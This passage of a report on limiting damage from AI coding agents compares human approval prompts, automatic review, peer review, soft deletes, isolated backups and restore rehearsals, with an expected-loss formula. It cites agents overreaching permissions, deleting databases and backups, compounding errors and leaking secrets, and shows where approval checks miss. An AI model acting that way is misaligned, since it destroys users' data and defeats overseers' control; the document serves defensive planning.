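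Anthropic wrote that auto mode was an improvement for people who had turned approval prompts off, but arguably a step backward for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. It has since gathered evidence that few people review that carefully. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

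Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session. By August, Claude Code's users were approving 97% of prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

Letting users write their own rules may not help either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Those who set rules in advance blocked less overreach than those who approved each action or relied on automatic review. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved most of the overreach when asked. If an agent never needs to delete backups, a company should forbid such deletions outright.

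Anthropic found earlier in 2026 that experienced users approved everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works for an edit that the user can reverse, but it is too slow for a deletion that takes nine seconds.

### Automatic review and peer review

Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after the Cost Explorer interruption. A colleague decides whether to grant access, whereas auto mode judges individual actions during the work. The colleague may know things that aren't recorded anywhere, such as that guests change over on Saturdays. But access approved for a small repair also permits other actions unless the permissions are narrow. Amazon hasn't published how often its reviewers refuse requests or what they miss, so nobody can compare their error rate with auto mode's.

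The two also differ in how many decisions they can handle. The median decision time with Hossain and colleagues' best prompt was 33 seconds. At that rate, a person would need about 92 hours to review 10,000 tool calls, but only 44 minutes to review the 80 (0.8%) that appear irreversible.

People may also take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans. Reviewing one proposed deletion, with its consequences stated, is a different task from answering the fiftieth prompt of the day. This helps reconcile Anthropic's experiment with its continuing advice that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

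A company can therefore use automatic review for ordinary work and require a colleague's approval for actions at the hard-to-recover and irreversible levels. An agent's good record shouldn't remove the approval requirement. Jarmak points out that hundreds of successful restarts are not evidence that an agent can safely replace credentials, and recommends always requiring approval for irreversible actions.

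### Delays, deletion protection and backups

The delay before a soft delete becomes permanent, such as Railway's 48 hours for volumes, must be longer than the longest time a loss could go unnoticed, which may be the length of a holiday closure. The agent must not have permission to shorten the delay or empty the trash early. A soft delete protects only against deletion, so if an agent overwrites every arrival date with the same day, the trash won't contain the original dates.

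Deletion protection makes the provider refuse to delete a resource until somebody turns the setting off. Anyone with enough permission can turn it off, as Grigorev acknowledged after the DataTalks.Club loss, so only a separate administrator's account should have that permission. The setting usually protects only the database as a whole, so someone with the right password can still delete the rows inside it.

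Backups cover both cases if the agent can't reach them. Jarmak's rule is that no credential available to the agent should allow anyone to delete, rewrite or replace a backup, or shorten how long the company keeps it. At the cottage company, the backup system could run in a separate cloud account and copy the production database each night with a read-only credential. Production would hold no credential for the backup account, so even an agent with full control of production couldn't delete the copies. The agent could still check the time of the last backup on a read-only status page.

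As PocketOS found, one event can destroy both the original and its backup if they share a failure domain. Such a backup may still help if a single file is damaged, so it can look adequate for years.

Separate backups can also fail if the company doesn't keep them long enough. Once a table has been emptied, every new backup contains the empty table. If the company keeps only the last seven nightly copies and notices the loss on the eighth day, none of them contains the lost data.

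The only way to know that a backup works is to restore it. The copy may be incomplete, its decryption key may be missing, or the only person with permission to restore it may have left. A rehearsal should restore the data to an isolated database, compare the row count with production, start the application and record how long the whole process takes. It also shows how much recent work would be lost. If the backup ran at 2 a.m. and the deletion happened at 5 p.m., the company would lose 15 hours of bookings.

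Waghmare and Sufi's experiments show why instructions for undoing an action aren't enough. In Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, the documented way to undo a commit restored the files but lost the record of a merge in progress. Restoring a whole file from a saved copy erased a colleague's later edits in all eight cases that had them. For the same reason, the cottage company should restore its backup beside the live database and copy across only the missing rows, so that it keeps bookings made since the accident.

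### Estimating the remaining loss

A simple formula combines approval and recovery:

expected loss = *N* × *p* × *L* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*)

Here *N* is the number of dangerous actions the agent attempts in a year, *p* is the share that are mistakes, and *L* is the average loss from a mistake that nobody stops or repairs. Approval catches a share *c* of the mistakes, and recovery prevents a share *r* of the remaining loss.

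As an invented example, suppose a company's agent attempts 1,000 dangerous actions a year, one in 1,000 is a mistake, and each mistake would cost $200,000. Approval catches 80% of mistakes, and recovery prevents 90% of the remaining loss. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.001 × $200,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = $4,000 a year. It would be $20,000 without approval and $40,000 without recovery.

| Change to one term | Expected loss a year |
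|---|---|
| No change | $4,000 |
| 500 dangerous actions instead of 1,000 | $2,000 |
| One mistake in 2,000 actions instead of 1,000 | $2,000 |
| $100,000 lost per mistake instead of $200,000 | $2,000 |
| Approval catches 90% instead of 80% | $2,000 |
| Approval catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did | $17,280 |
| Recovery prevents 95% instead of 90% | $2,000 |
| Recovery prevents nothing, because the backups disappeared too | $40,000 |

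Raising the recovered share from 90% to 95% has the same effect as halving the number of dangerous actions, because it halves the unrecovered loss. The average loss can mislead, because if recovery either works completely or fails completely, an average of $4,000 a year means about a 2% chance each year of losing $200,000, which could close a small company. The formula also omits the cost of reviewers' time and of wrongly blocking repairs. The estimate should include the cost of being offline during a restoration by using a lower value of *r*.

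Multiplying the terms assumes that they are independent, but often they aren't, since large losses may be the hardest to recover from. Suppose that out of ten mistakes, nine would cost $20,000 each and one, which deletes the database with its backups, would cost $1.82 million. The average is still $200,000, and recovery still works in 90% of cases. But if the large loss is the unrecoverable one, the expected loss is $36,400 a year, about nine times the formula's answer.

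Two checks can also miss the same mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116, but they refused only 6. A company that adds a second reviewer should therefore expect less benefit than multiplying the two miss rates suggests.

Mistakes within a session are also linked. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has studied automated incident response, on how an agent can make a wrong decision and then make it worse by acting on it. The expected loss rises if a later action destroys the means of repairing an earlier one, for example when an agent deletes a table and then clears old backups to make room for a new backup.

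*r* is close to zero for disclosure because no backup can reverse a leak. Leaks of secrets made up 17% of the harmful operations in Zhong and colleagues' reports. If all the mistakes in the example were disclosures, the expected loss would be $40,000 a year however good the backups were. The company can replace a leaked password to prevent further use, but it can't take back guests' addresses or the dates when their cottages are empty.
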